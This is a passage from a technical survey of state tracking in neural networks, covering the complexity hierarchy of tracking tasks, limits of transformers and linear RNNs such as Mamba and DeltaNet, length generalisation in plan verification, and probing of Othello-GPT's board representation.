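Each level includes the ones above it in the table. Variables have a finite range, so x = x + 5 has to wrap around, as a clock does.

The basic example of overwriting is the *flip-flop* task, which is to recall the most recent value written to a memory cell. Its monoid is the same as the door's, with "write a" and "write b" in place of "open" and "close". At this level, repeating an action or a sequence of actions eventually stops making any difference.

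The toggle button fails that test because the light keeps changing with every press. *Parity* is the task of telling whether the button has been pressed an odd or even number of times. Its monoid has two elements, toggle (T) and do nothing (N), and T followed by T equals N.

The *S5 task* is to track five items through a series of reorderings, each of which can be any of the 120 possible. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of reading a list of swaps of numbered balls and working out where ball 5 ends up. Tracking reorderings takes at least five items to reach the top level, and with four or fewer it is at the same level as the toggle.

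### Building any monoid from simple parts

Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that a cascade of simple parts can simulate any finite monoid. In a cascade, each part responds to the incoming action and the current values of the parts before it. For example, a cascade of two toggle switches can count to four. The first switch flips at every press, and the second flips only if the first was on just before the press. Starting from off-off, they go through on-off, off-on and on-on, then return to off-off.

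The parts are memory cells and *simple groups*. A group is a monoid in which, for every member, some member undoes it, and a simple group is one that no cascade of smaller parts can replace. Counters that wrap at a prime number are simple groups, and the toggle is the counter that wraps at two. In other simple groups, the order of steps matters. The smallest of these has 60 members, which are the reorderings of five items that an even number of swaps can produce.

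The four levels differ in which parts a cascade needs. Write-once cells are enough for the lowest level, and memory cells are enough for the next. Self-updating values, at the third level, also need counters. For example, the 24 reorderings of four items break down into counters that return to zero after two or three steps. The S5 task, at the highest level, needs the 60-member group.

A layered network is a cascade, because each layer uses the outputs of the layers below. If each part has a block of layers that can simulate it, a stack of these blocks can simulate the whole monoid.

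### Where planning actions fall

A STRIPS world is a short cascade. Each atom is a memory cell that actions set to true or false, and one write-once cell above them records whether any action so far had an unmet precondition. The cascade has no counters, so plain STRIPS belongs to the overwriting level. This fits the star-free result in *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL* (Lin and Bercher, 2022), since the star-free languages are exactly the aperiodic ones.

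STRIPS covers only part of this level. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016) prove in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* that taking the same STRIPS action twice in a row leaves the same state as taking it once. So no STRIPS problem can require exactly three presses of one button, although a cascade of memory cells can count to three and stop. STRIPS can still express the flip-flop. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* constructs a STRIPS problem whose valid plans are exactly the sequences in which a particular value was written last.

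With conditional effects, STRIPS can reach the top level. Höller and colleagues prove that it can then express exactly the regular languages, which are the sets of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. Their construction has one atom for each state of the machine, and each action has one conditional effect for each state, such as "if the machine is in state 3, it is now in state 7". A toggle button needs only two conditional effects, one that turns the light off if it is on and one that turns it on if it is off.

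Conditional effects alone do not make a world's state hard to compute. For example, opening the door causes a draught only if the window is open, but two memory cells, one for the door and one for the window, are enough to determine whether there is a draught.

The difficulty depends on how much the name of an action reveals about its result. If the trace contains "turn on" and "turn off" instead of "press", the latest of these actions determines the current state. Similarly, in the sliding-tile puzzle, an action that names the tile and both squares only overwrites recorded positions, but if each action is just "up", "down", "left" or "right", tracking the eight tiles is as hard as the S5 task. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for chess. If the notation gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, 12 moves can swap two pieces, so tracking the board is at least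 as hard as the S5 task. They note that standard notation, which also names the type of piece, may be easier.

An experimenter can therefore change the level of a task by rewording the actions, without changing the world at all.

It is hard to say how often ordinary programs go beyond overwriting. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses a measure called *sensitivity*, roughly the share of steps at which a changed value could alter the final result. Median sensitivity is 0.08 for its overwriting problems and about 0.75 for the two higher levels. Many of the short Python functions in the CruxEval collection have very low sensitivity, and many have very high sensitivity. This suggests that real code often involves the harder levels, though sensitivity is only an indirect sign of them.

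### Why fixed depth probably rules out the S5 task

The argument comes from the theory of circuits, which are networks of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Two classes of problems matter here:

- *TC0* contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length, and a gate may test whether at least k of its inputs are 1.
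- *NC1* contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the depth may grow with the logarithm of the length. The S5 task is in NC1, because multiplying in pairs takes a logarithmic number of rounds.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most specialists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and *logarithmic precision* can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each stored number grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a position or a count. A circuit of fixed depth can compute one layer, and the number of layers does not grow with the input, so a circuit of fixed depth can also compute the whole network.

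Barrington proved in 1989 that the S5 task is *complete* for NC1, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be translated into it. If a transformer of this kind solved the S5 task at every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1 and the two classes would be equal. No such transformer exists if, as is widely conjectured, the two classes differ.

The translation works because reorderings can implement logic gates. Let p and q be two reorderings whose order matters, and let the sequence p, q, undo p, undo q include p and undo p only if bit A is 1, and q and undo q only if bit B is 1. If either bit is 0, the remaining steps cancel and every item ends up back in its place. If both are 1, some items end up displaced, so the sequence computes "A and B". With five items, one can choose p and q so that the displacement is a reordering of the same type as p and q, and then use it in further gates, nested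 to any depth. With four items, the displacements always vanish by the third level of nesting.

This result applies only when sequence length is unbounded. A large enough transformer can solve the S5 task for all sequences up to a given length, and combining updates in pairs takes only 20 rounds for a million updates. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out correct answers on most sequences.

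Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers networks needed to reach 90% accuracy on the 60-member group as the sequences grew. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried, while transformers needed more layers for longer sequences. But transformers also needed more layers as sequences grew on another 60-member group at the soluble level, where the theorem does not apply. A transformer may therefore fail on long sequences because training did not find a solution, or because transformers cannot do everything in TC0.

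### Recurrent networks with linear updates

An ordinary recurrent network can run any finite-state machine with a single layer. But it has to process tokens one after another, which makes training on long sequences slow. *State-space models* avoid this with a linear update:

hᵢ = Aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input at step i, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. How we group the matrices in a product doesn't change the result, so a computer can calculate it in parallel, as with the door actions.

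Merrill and colleagues prove that two well-known models of this type, S4 and Mamba, are limited to TC0, just as transformers are. S4 uses the same matrix A at every step. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in h by a separate factor. Circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product. Intuitively, diagonal matrices are also a poor fit for tracking swaps, because they give the same product in any order, while the order of swaps matters. When Merrill and colleagues let each token determine a full matrix, one layer could represent and learn the task.

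Mamba also has difficulty with parity. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, using a state that is a single number h. If each press of the button replaces h with −h + 1, then h starts at 0 and alternates between 1 and 0, as the light alternates between on and off. This update multiplies h by −1, but Mamba can only multiply it by factors between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, for example, h goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. After enough presses, h is too close to 2 to show whether the number of presses was odd or even.

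In larger matrices, *eigenvalues* have the same role as this factor. An eigenvalue is the amount by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction, and a negative eigenvalue also reverses them.

*Gated DeltaNet*, a more flexible linear layer, keeps a matrix S as its memory and updates it at each token t:

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

The identity matrix I leaves everything unchanged. The key kₜ, a vector of length 1, determines where to write, and vₜ is what to write. The number βₜ sets the strength of the write, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, can fade the whole memory. Suppose α is 1 and the key points at the first row of S:

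- With β = 0, nothing changes.
- With β = 1, the update erases the first row, writes v there and leaves the other rows alone. This is the STRIPS rule in numerical form: delete, add, keep everything else.
- With β = 2 and v = 0, the first row changes sign, which is a toggle.

If the key instead points along the difference between two rows, β = 2 and v = 0 swap those rows.

When α is 1, the eigenvalue in the direction of the key is 1 − β. The original design kept β between 0 and 1, so it allowed overwriting but not sign changes or swaps. Grazzi and colleagues raised the upper limit of β to 2 in DeltaNet, the version without α, and made a matching change to Mamba. They trained the networks on parity with sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's best score rose from 0.000 to 1.000 and DeltaNet's from 0.017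 to 1.000.

On the S5 task, a single DeltaNet layer with the wider range learned to track swaps. Arbitrary reorderings can take up to four swaps each, and no network got whole sequences of 30 right. Spreading each reordering over four tokens helped, and a five-layer network then stayed accurate up to about 50 reorderings.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned the S5 task into Python sessions that shuffle variables and occasionally print one. A DeltaNet with the wider β range learned to predict the printed values and stayed correct on longer sessions than it had trained on, while a transformer of the same size did not learn the task. According to the theory, some head must set β close to 2, and the researchers found one head, in layer 12, that did so consistently. Restricting that head's β to the old range sharply reduced accuracy,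 while restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. This intervention confirmed that the network relied on the head they had used the theory to find.

Their sessions show every swap, but real programs also branch on random numbers or hidden data. A network must then track how likely each state is. Siems and colleagues show that the natural way to do this with a linear update fails on some sequences because the stored values shrink exponentially.

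### What rounding changes

Grazzi and colleagues also proved that a linear recurrent network whose eigenvalues are all non-negative cannot solve parity at every length. They state the theorem for finite precision, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* points out that it assumes exact multiplication. If the network rounds each product, the theorem no longer holds.

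The counterexample is a Gated DeltaNet layer with β = 1 that stores every number as a multiple of 1/25. At each press, it multiplies a pair of numbers by this matrix, whose eigenvalues are 0 and 1:

(1/25) × [16 12; 12 9]

The state starts at (9, 8), in units of 1/25. The top row gives 16 × 9 / 25 = 5.76 and 12 × 8 / 25 = 3.84, which round to 6 and 4, for a total of 10. The bottom row gives 4.32 and 2.88, which round to 4 and 3, for a total of 7. So the state after one press is (10, 7). The same calculation then returns it to (9, 8). The state keeps alternating between these two values, so the network can read from it whether the number of presses is odd or even. With exact arithmetic, the first press would give (9.6, 7.2) and further presses would not change it.

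This shows that a suitable network exists, but not that trained networks use rounding this way. A trained network that did would be fragile, because running it at higher numerical precision could stop it from tracking the light.

Even without rounding, non-negative eigenvalues rule out less than one might think. The same paper gives two matrices whose only eigenvalue is 1 but whose product is equivalent to a rotation by a sixth of a turn. A general linear network can use them to count repetitions of a two-symbol pattern. Gated DeltaNet cannot produce these particular matrices, and its exact reach with β between 0 and 1 is unknown. The paper proves that it covers the whole overwriting level and part of the soluble one. (A summary sentence in the paper describes it as limited to the overwriting level, which contradicts that theorem.)

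### Why written steps add computing power

Everything said so far applies to transformers that answer in a single pass. With a chain of thought, each token a transformer writes becomes input for the next pass through all its layers, so the number of sequential steps it can compute grows with the number of tokens it writes.

For the S5 task, the transformer can write out the current order of the items after each swap. The next order then depends only on the last one written and the next swap. With 120 orders and ten possible swaps, a fixed table of 1,200 cases covers every step, however long the sequence is. Finding the last written order means recalling the latest value, as in the flip-flop task.

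In a paper published in 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a small change to how they normalise their vectors can recognise every regular language if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. This result covers all four levels. In the same year, Zhiyuan Li and three colleagues showed that T written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, because the transformer can write down the output of one gate at a time.

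The number of steps has to grow with the sequence, so a log of 10,000 updates may need 10,000 written states. An error in one state carries over to the states that follow.

An experiment by Siems and colleagues shows how much a transformer can depend on visible states. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on the Python sessions. The model could follow swaps when the session printed a value after every command, but its accuracy fell quickly as the researchers spaced the printed values further apart. These values reveal only part of the state, so they provide less information than a full written record.

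### How precision and attention change the verdict

Theorems about transformers often concern different idealised machines. Softmax attention spreads its weight over all positions. With a fixed number of bits, a head can favour the latest write only so strongly, and in a long enough sequence the many older writes can outweigh it. Logarithmic precision lets a network store exact counts. *Averaging hard attention*, a common idealisation, attends equally to all positions that share the highest score. A network that uses it can solve parity by counting the presses and taking the remainder after division by two.

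In the table, "yes" means that for every task at that level, some network of that type gives the right answer for inputs of any length. "No*" depends on TC0 and NC1 being different.

| Architecture and assumptions | Written once | Overwritten | Updated from itself | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, fixed precision | yes | at most some | no | no |
| Softmax attention, fixed precision except in the attention sums | yes | some, but not the flip-flop | no | no |
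| Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | yes | at least some | open | no* |
| Hard attention to the latest match, no position signal | yes | yes | no | no |
| Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision | yes | yes | yes | no* |
| Diagonal linear recurrence with non-negative factors (as in Mamba), finite precision | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gated DeltaNet, β from 0 to 1, fixed precision with rounding | yes | yes | some, including parity | open |
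| Gated DeltaNet, β from 0 to 2, fixed precision | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary recurrent network | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Transformer that writes out the state after each update | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The entry "at most some" depends on how the network adds numbers. Under one model of arithmetic, fixed-precision softmax attention can handle only values that are written once. If the attention adds floating-point numbers from left to right and rounds after each addition, it can also handle some overwriting.

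Real language models use a fixed number of bits and accept inputs of limited length, so no row of the table describes them exactly. The table is more useful for comparing designs. For instance, it suggests that softmax attention is a poor fit for STRIPS worlds, which need the kind of recall that hard attention provides. The gap that Núñez-Molina and colleagues found between stick-breaking and softmax attention is consistent with this, because stick-breaking closely imitates hard attention. But their long traces had only about 200 actions, and a theorem about all lengths cannot explain a failure at 200. Explaining that failure requires knowing which solutions training finds.

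## When does learning from short action sequences carry over to long ones?

A network trained on traces of up to 50 actions might work on traces of any length if its architecture can represent an exact solution. But many other solutions fit the training traces equally well and fail on longer ones. Whether gradient descent finds a solution that works on longer traces seems to depend largely on how an action's effects relate to the state before it, and partly on details such as how the network encodes each action's position.

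### Shortcuts

The idea that transformers learn shortcuts in state tracking comes from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, which Bingbin Liu and four colleagues presented in 2023. A recurrent network processes T actions in T steps. They call a transformer a shortcut if it gives the same answers on sequences of length T with far fewer than T layers. They proved that for any finite-state machine the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of T, and that for many machines a fixed number is enough. When they trained transformers to simulate various machines, the transformers learned shortcuts with ordinary training, but these were brittle on unfamiliar sequences.

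A shortcut can be exact, but it can also contain a part that works only within the training range. For example, a network might have to track whether a light with a toggle button is on. Attention can find what share of the tokens are presses, which gives the number of presses, and later computations can turn that number into "on" or "off". If no training sequence has more than 40 presses, the network needs a function that alternates correctly from 0 to 40, but the training data don't determine its value at 41. Deciding which of two counts is larger is easier, because the same comparison works for counts of any size.

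### A language of counting

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is a small programming language built on such comparisons. B-RASP, the language behind the STRIPS Transformer, finds the latest position that meets a condition. C-RASP instead counts the positions that do:

C(i) := # [ j ≤ i ] P(j)

Here C(i) is the number of positions up to i where P is true. A program can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". It can't compute the remainder when a count is divided by a number, or look up the most recent matching position. A version called C-RASP[Pos] can also check the token a fixed distance back. Softmax attention is well suited to counting because a head that weights every position equally outputs an average, and the average of zeros and ones is the number of ones divided by the length.

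In 2025 Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and six others proved that transformers trained by an idealised procedure generalise to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP[Pos] program. The procedure picks the simplest transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2. If n is large enough, that transformer is also correct up to length n. This is because only finitely many algorithms are at least as simple as a correct one, and each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so long enough training inputs rule them all out. Real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs, and the theorem doesn't give the input length required. The result is therefore only a prediction for real networks, but it has often been right.

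*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, by Sarrof, Hahn and colleagues, applies this theory to planning. Given a starting state, a plan and a goal, the transformer must decide whether every action is allowed and the plan reaches the goal.

### Coloured balls under two sets of rules

In their Colors domain, one action puts balls of a given colour into a bag and another removes all balls of that colour from it. Under the strict rules, one can add a colour only if the bag has none of it, and remove a colour only if the bag has some. Under the loose rules, both actions are always allowed, and a redundant one changes nothing. Suppose a bag starts empty and three actions involve red:

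| Actions | Additions minus removals | Red in the bag? | Allowed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| add, remove, add | 1 | yes | both sets of rules |
| add, add, remove | 1 | no | loose rules only |

Under the strict rules, additions and removals alternate, so the difference between their counts is 1 when red is in the bag and 0 when it is not. If the bag starts with red in it, the program adds 1. The door world works the same way, with openings and closings. Sarrof and colleagues call a domain *well-formed* if, in every state that can arise, every effect of an allowed action changes the state. They prove that, for any such domain, a C-RASP[Pos] program can verify plans. The program uses the counts just before each action to check its preconditions, and the final counts to check the goal. A forbidden action makes the later counts wrong, but by then the program has marked the plan as invalid.

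Counting is also enough in *delete-free* domains, where actions only make atoms true. An atom is true if it was true at the start or if at least one action has added it.

Under the loose rules, the two sequences in the table have the same counts but end in different states. To tell them apart, the network has to find the last action that involved red. Checking a fixed distance back doesn't help, because any number of actions with other colours may follow that action. This is the flip-flop task, and Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that no C-RASP[Pos] program can do it. So although an idealised hard-attention transformer can represent every STRIPS domain, the theory predicts that ordinary softmax transformers won't learn some of them in a form that works at every length.

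### When an effect depends on the state

Lights Out is a puzzle in which the goal is to turn off every light on a 5×5 grid. Pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. If an action specifies only which light to press, its effects are conditional on which of those lights are already on.

Sarrof and colleagues prove that verifying plans for this kind of puzzle can be as hard as computing parity. Suppose three lights in a row are all off. Pressing the first light switches the first two, and pressing the second switches all three. Pressing the first and then the second therefore switches only the third, while pressing any light twice changes nothing. In a sequence made up of these two kinds of pairs, all the lights end up off exactly when the number of first-then-second pairs is even. No C-RASP[Pos] program can determine whether that number is even for sequences of every length.

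The puzzle can also be written without conditional effects by having a separate action for each light and each combination of on and off among the lights it affects. A corner light affects three lights and needs 8 actions, an edge light needs 16, and an interior light needs 32, for 512 in all. Every effect now changes the state, so the domain is well-formed and counting works. But the person or program writing the trace must know which lights were on before each press, and so does part of the state tracking that the network would otherwise do.

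### More objects than in training

C-RASP assumes a fixed vocabulary, but longer plans often involve more objects. Sarrof and colleagues therefore extend it to C*-RASP, which fixes the names of actions and predicates but allows any number of object names. A C*-RASP program can only test whether two tokens match or differ by a fixed amount in their numbering, not whether a token is a particular object, such as "ball 7". For example, to check whether a robot may pick up a ball in a room, the program searches the starting state for a statement that places the same ball in the same room, which works for any number of balls.

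Well-formed and delete-free domains provably have C*-RASP programs, and some domains outside these classes provably do not. Even when a program exists, a network needs a trained vector for every object name that may appear in its input. In the theory, object numbers are randomly shifted during training, so that every name occurs even though no single example contains them all. In the experiments, names were drawn at random from one fixed pool, so the longer test plans had more objects at once, but not necessarily names that were new to the network.

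### Tests on plans of up to 200 actions

The networks had eight layers and used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a learned vector for each position. They trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions, half of them valid, and had to label each one "correct" or "incorrect". The tests used plans of 101 to 200 actions, where guessing would score 50%.

In Heavy Grippers, another domain tested besides Colors and Lights Out, a robot carries balls between rooms. It can pick up a heavy ball only when its battery is charged, and moving recharges the battery. As the theory predicted, both the well-formed and the delete-free versions generalised.

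In the main tests, longer plans also had more objects. Further tests varied one at a time, with these results:

| Test | Well-formed | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Colors, 100 actions, 13 objects | 99.98% | 80.2% (loose rules) |
| Colors, 100 actions, 15 objects | 99.5% | 66.6% (loose rules) |
| Colors, 15 objects, 181–200 actions | 99.3% | 63.5% (loose rules) |
| Heavy Grippers, 100 actions, 121–140 objects | 100% | 96.2% (delete-free) |
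| Heavy Grippers, 140 objects, 180–199 actions | 98.1% | 90.1% (delete-free) |

With loose rules, the networks were nearly perfect on Colors plans like those in training, so their later errors are failures to generalise. Adding objects caused errors even when the plans were no longer than those in training.

In Lights Out, the network generalised perfectly when the puzzle was rewritten without conditional effects. With conditional effects, its accuracy stayed at chance, even on plans of the lengths used in training. It never learned that version of the task, which is a more basic failure than the one the theorem predicts.

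The success of the rewritten version is also weaker evidence for counting than it looks. Sarrof and colleagues made each invalid Lights Out plan by replacing the last action of a valid one. The last press in a valid plan turns off every light still on, so all the lights it affects must be on beforehand. Any other press at that point would affect at least one light that is off, and the action's name in the rewritten version shows this. A network could therefore judge every plan correctly from its last action alone. Colors is a better test because the replaced action could be anywhere in the plan.

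### How common are well-formed domains?

Sarrof and colleagues checked the ten domains in the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition by hand. For seven of them, the official problem generators produce only well-formed instances.

The generator matters because the action definitions alone often don't show that a domain is well-formed. In Ferry, boarding a car makes "the car is on the ferry" true without requiring it to be false beforehand. But the generator gives every car exactly one location on land at the start, and boarding removes the car from that location, so an allowed boarding always changes the state. Satellite is not well-formed, because a satellite can take an image that it already has.

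The theorem shows only that some STRIPS domains cannot be learned, so a domain that isn't well-formed may still be learnable. For instance, if nothing deletes an image, it is enough to check whether at least one action has taken it.

Making a domain well-formed can also change the world it describes. In the well-formed version of Heavy Grippers, the robot can move only when its battery is not charged, because otherwise recharging would be redundant. Plans that make sense in the original domain become invalid.

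### Why did softmax transformers fail on Ferry?

The theory seems to conflict with the results of Núñez-Molina and colleagues. Ferry is well-formed, at least with starting states like the competition's, so softmax transformers should generalise on it. Yet in the version with eight cars, their softmax decoders passed only 25.8% of test traces with sinusoidal positions and 53.0% with rotary positions, against 99.9% for the decoder with stick-breaking attention. The two studies differ in several ways:

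| | Plan verification study | STRIPS Transformer study |
|---|---|---|
| Longest plan in training and in tests | 100 and 200 actions | 50 and 200 actions |
| Valid actions in the longest training traces | up to 100 | about 25 |
| Position signal | learned vector for each position | sinusoidal or rotary |
| What counts as correct | one verdict on the whole plan | a correct output for every action |

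The sinusoidal decoder's scores are what one would expect if it passed nearly every test trace within the training length and almost none of the longer ones. Test traces were equally likely to have any length from 0 to 200 actions, so about 25% were no longer than the training traces. In four of the five domains, the decoder scored between 23.7% and 28.1%. In the large maze, where half of the test traces were within the training length, it scored 51.0%.

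If that inference is right, the strict scoring can't explain the failure. On Ferry, the sinusoidal decoder passed 99.9% of the training traces, and at the same error rate per action it would also have passed well over 95% of traces with 200 actions. The length of the test traces, which were up to four times as long, isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the failures must have begun just above 50 actions.

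Invalid actions are another possible cause, but they are unlikely to have distorted the counts. Half of the actions in the training traces were invalid, and counting them would give the wrong state, but Núñez-Molina and colleagues prevented later positions from attending to them during training. The invalid actions did make the tests less like the training data, because the number of valid actions rose from about 25 in training to as many as 200 in the tests.

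The most likely explanation is the position signal. A test trace with more than 50 actions usually reaches positions that no training trace reached. The theory assumes that training shifts each example by a random amount, so the network learns to work at every position it will need. The descriptions of the STRIPS Transformer study and the GPT-2 experiments don't mention such shifts, but the GPT-2 networks trained on blocks of 4,096 tokens that each held several examples. If the position numbers continued from one example to the next, the effect would have been much the same as shifting. Without this or a similar effect, the vectors for later positions would have kept their random initial values, and the high scores on long plans would be hard to explain.

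The theory covers only learned position vectors and networks without a position signal, not rotary encoding. On Ferry, the rotary decoder scored 53%, which is about what a network would score if it passed every trace of up to roughly 105 actions and failed every longer one.

This is an inference from published scores. Training the softmax decoder on Ferry again, with shifted positions or none, would test it. The result would also help explain why stick-breaking attention succeeded. Núñez-Molina and colleagues replaced softmax and removed the position signal at the same time, so removing the signal may account for some of the improvement on well-formed domains.

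### When part of what happened is hidden

In all these experiments the trace names every action, as it does in the Python sessions on which DeltaNet learned to track shuffled variables.

When a program branches on hidden data, or a network skips a long loop and has to guess its result, the network needs a probability for each possible state, which Siems and colleagues call a belief. They write its update as

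b′ = f(T Z b)

Z assigns zero probability to every state that the latest output rules out. T moves probability between states according to the action, and f divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1.

Suppose a program holds two variables in a known order, swaps them with probability one half, and then prints the first, which is unchanged. The belief goes from (1, 0) to (½, ½) and back to (1, 0). A linear recurrent network can apply T and Z, which are matrices, but it can't apply f, which is nonlinear. Without f, the belief after the print is (½, 0). The ratio between the two numbers is still correct, but each repetition halves the first number, which falls to about one millionth after 20 repetitions. At limited precision it eventually rounds to zero, and the network loses the state.

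A network of this kind could therefore do well on short sessions and fail on long ones even if it had learned every update correctly. A non-linear recurrent network can avoid the problem by rescaling at each step. The result applies to the most natural way of storing a belief in a linear network, and other ways might not have this weakness.

### Predicting the next state instead of the next action

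Changing what the network predicts may also improve generalisation. In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next state on the way to a goal and compared them with transformers that predict the next action. They tested whether plans still worked with more objects than in training, for example 9 to 17 blocks after training on 4 to 7.

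Their models describe a state by counting patterns in the relations between objects, so the description has the same length however many objects there are. The comparison is a description with a fixed slot for each object. The table gives the percentage of larger problems solved with the best variant of each type.

| Domain | Next state, counted patterns | Next state, fixed slots | Next action, transformer |
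|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 50 | 0 | 13 |
| Gripper | 42 | 4 | 79 |
| VisitAll (visiting every cell of a grid) | 100 | 16 | 64 |
| Logistics | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next-state models did better in two domains, despite being much smaller, and worse in one. Gupta and colleagues report that their recurrent networks had 1 to 2 million parameters, while the best transformers had 25 to 35 million. They also report that the next-state models in Blocksworld learned from only nine problems.

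The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting states, because the next-state models were also small recurrent networks or decision trees rather than transformers. With fixed slots, models trained on the same target almost never succeeded. A program with the correct action model also helped choose actions. At each step it listed every state that one allowed action could reach, and the method chose the one closest to the prediction. The true state was therefore always available, so errors in tracking it could not build up.

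The models also never received an action as input. They learned to predict the next state in a good plan from the current state and the goal, while the symbolic program computed each action's effects. A fairer test of the training target would use the same transformer for both tasks, without access to the correct action model.

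## Do networks trained on game moves represent the board?

The planning networks of Núñez-Molina and colleagues had two aids that ordinary next-token prediction does not provide: labels on the invalid actions, and test actions that named the facts. A network trained on records of a board game has neither, and receives only lists of legal moves that don't mention a board. Since 2022, researchers have used such networks, mostly trained on Othello, to test whether next-move prediction alone produces a state that people can read and edit.

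### Othello as an action model

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a disc on an 8×8 board. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc. Opposing discs are trapped when they fill every square between the new disc and another of the player's discs along a row, column or diagonal. All the trapped discs then change colour.

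Black can open with C5, for example, because D5 is white and E5 is black. This move turns D5 black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6, each of which turns over a different disc.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes any game of this kind by a starting board, a rule V that lists the legal moves on a board, and a rule U that gives the board after a move. V corresponds to the preconditions in an action model, and U corresponds to the effects.

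In Othello, a move's legality and effects both depend heavily on the state of the board. The name of a move gives the square of the new disc but not which discs it flips. A disc in a corner can trap between 0 and 6 discs along each of three lines, and a legal move must trap at least one, so a single corner move has 7³ − 1 = 342 possible sets of effects. Othello resembles Lights Out in this way, but a game has at most 60 moves, so the theorems about sequences of unlimited length don't show what a network can do in Othello.

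### Training on moves alone

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. Each token's vector starts out random, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5.

The network was trained only to predict the next move. Moves in the games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move zero. To predict well, a network therefore has to learn the preconditions for a move, even though the training games contain no illegal moves.

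On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a version trained on about 140,000 championship games, the rate was 5.17%. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a network without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was 0.02%.

This result takes a lot of data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the same games. With all 20 million games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but with two million the rates were between 7.6% and 16.6%. When the best-trained models produced two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of the results were wrong, far more than two independent errors of under 0.1% would explain. Checking only whether the top-ranked move is legal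 is also a lenient test, and models do worse on stricter tests of coherence.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to predict from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

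A nonlinear probe might work out the board by itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns. The comparison with the untrained network makes this less likely, since the same kind of probe failed there. But it doesn't show that the network uses the board, so the researchers also edited it:

1. They ran the network on a partial game and chose one square to change.
2. At the position of the latest move, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the new value for that square.
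3. They let the network compute its next layer, adjusted the activations again, and continued in this way to the last layer.
4. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, taking as many predictions as there were legal moves.

Suppose Black has opened with C5 and the edit turns D5 back to white. White can play C4, C6 or E6 on the real board, but B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5 on the edited one. If the network computes its predictions from the encoded board, those last five moves should rank highest. No legal game leads to this position, so the network could not have memorised the answer.

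Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. Measured against the legal moves on the changed board, the network's predictions without an edit averaged 2.68 errors for reachable boards and 2.59 for unreachable ones. Editing the encoded board reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal move, so an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the cases had no mistake. This is strong evidence that the encoded board affects the next prediction.

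### Mine and yours

Linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75% for black and white.

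The two descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear classifier can't compute whether two yes-or-no facts match, because it can only add up separate pieces of evidence. The 75% is also close to what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc. On average about 47% of squares are empty during a game, so this probe would score 0.47 + 0.53 × ½, or about 73%.

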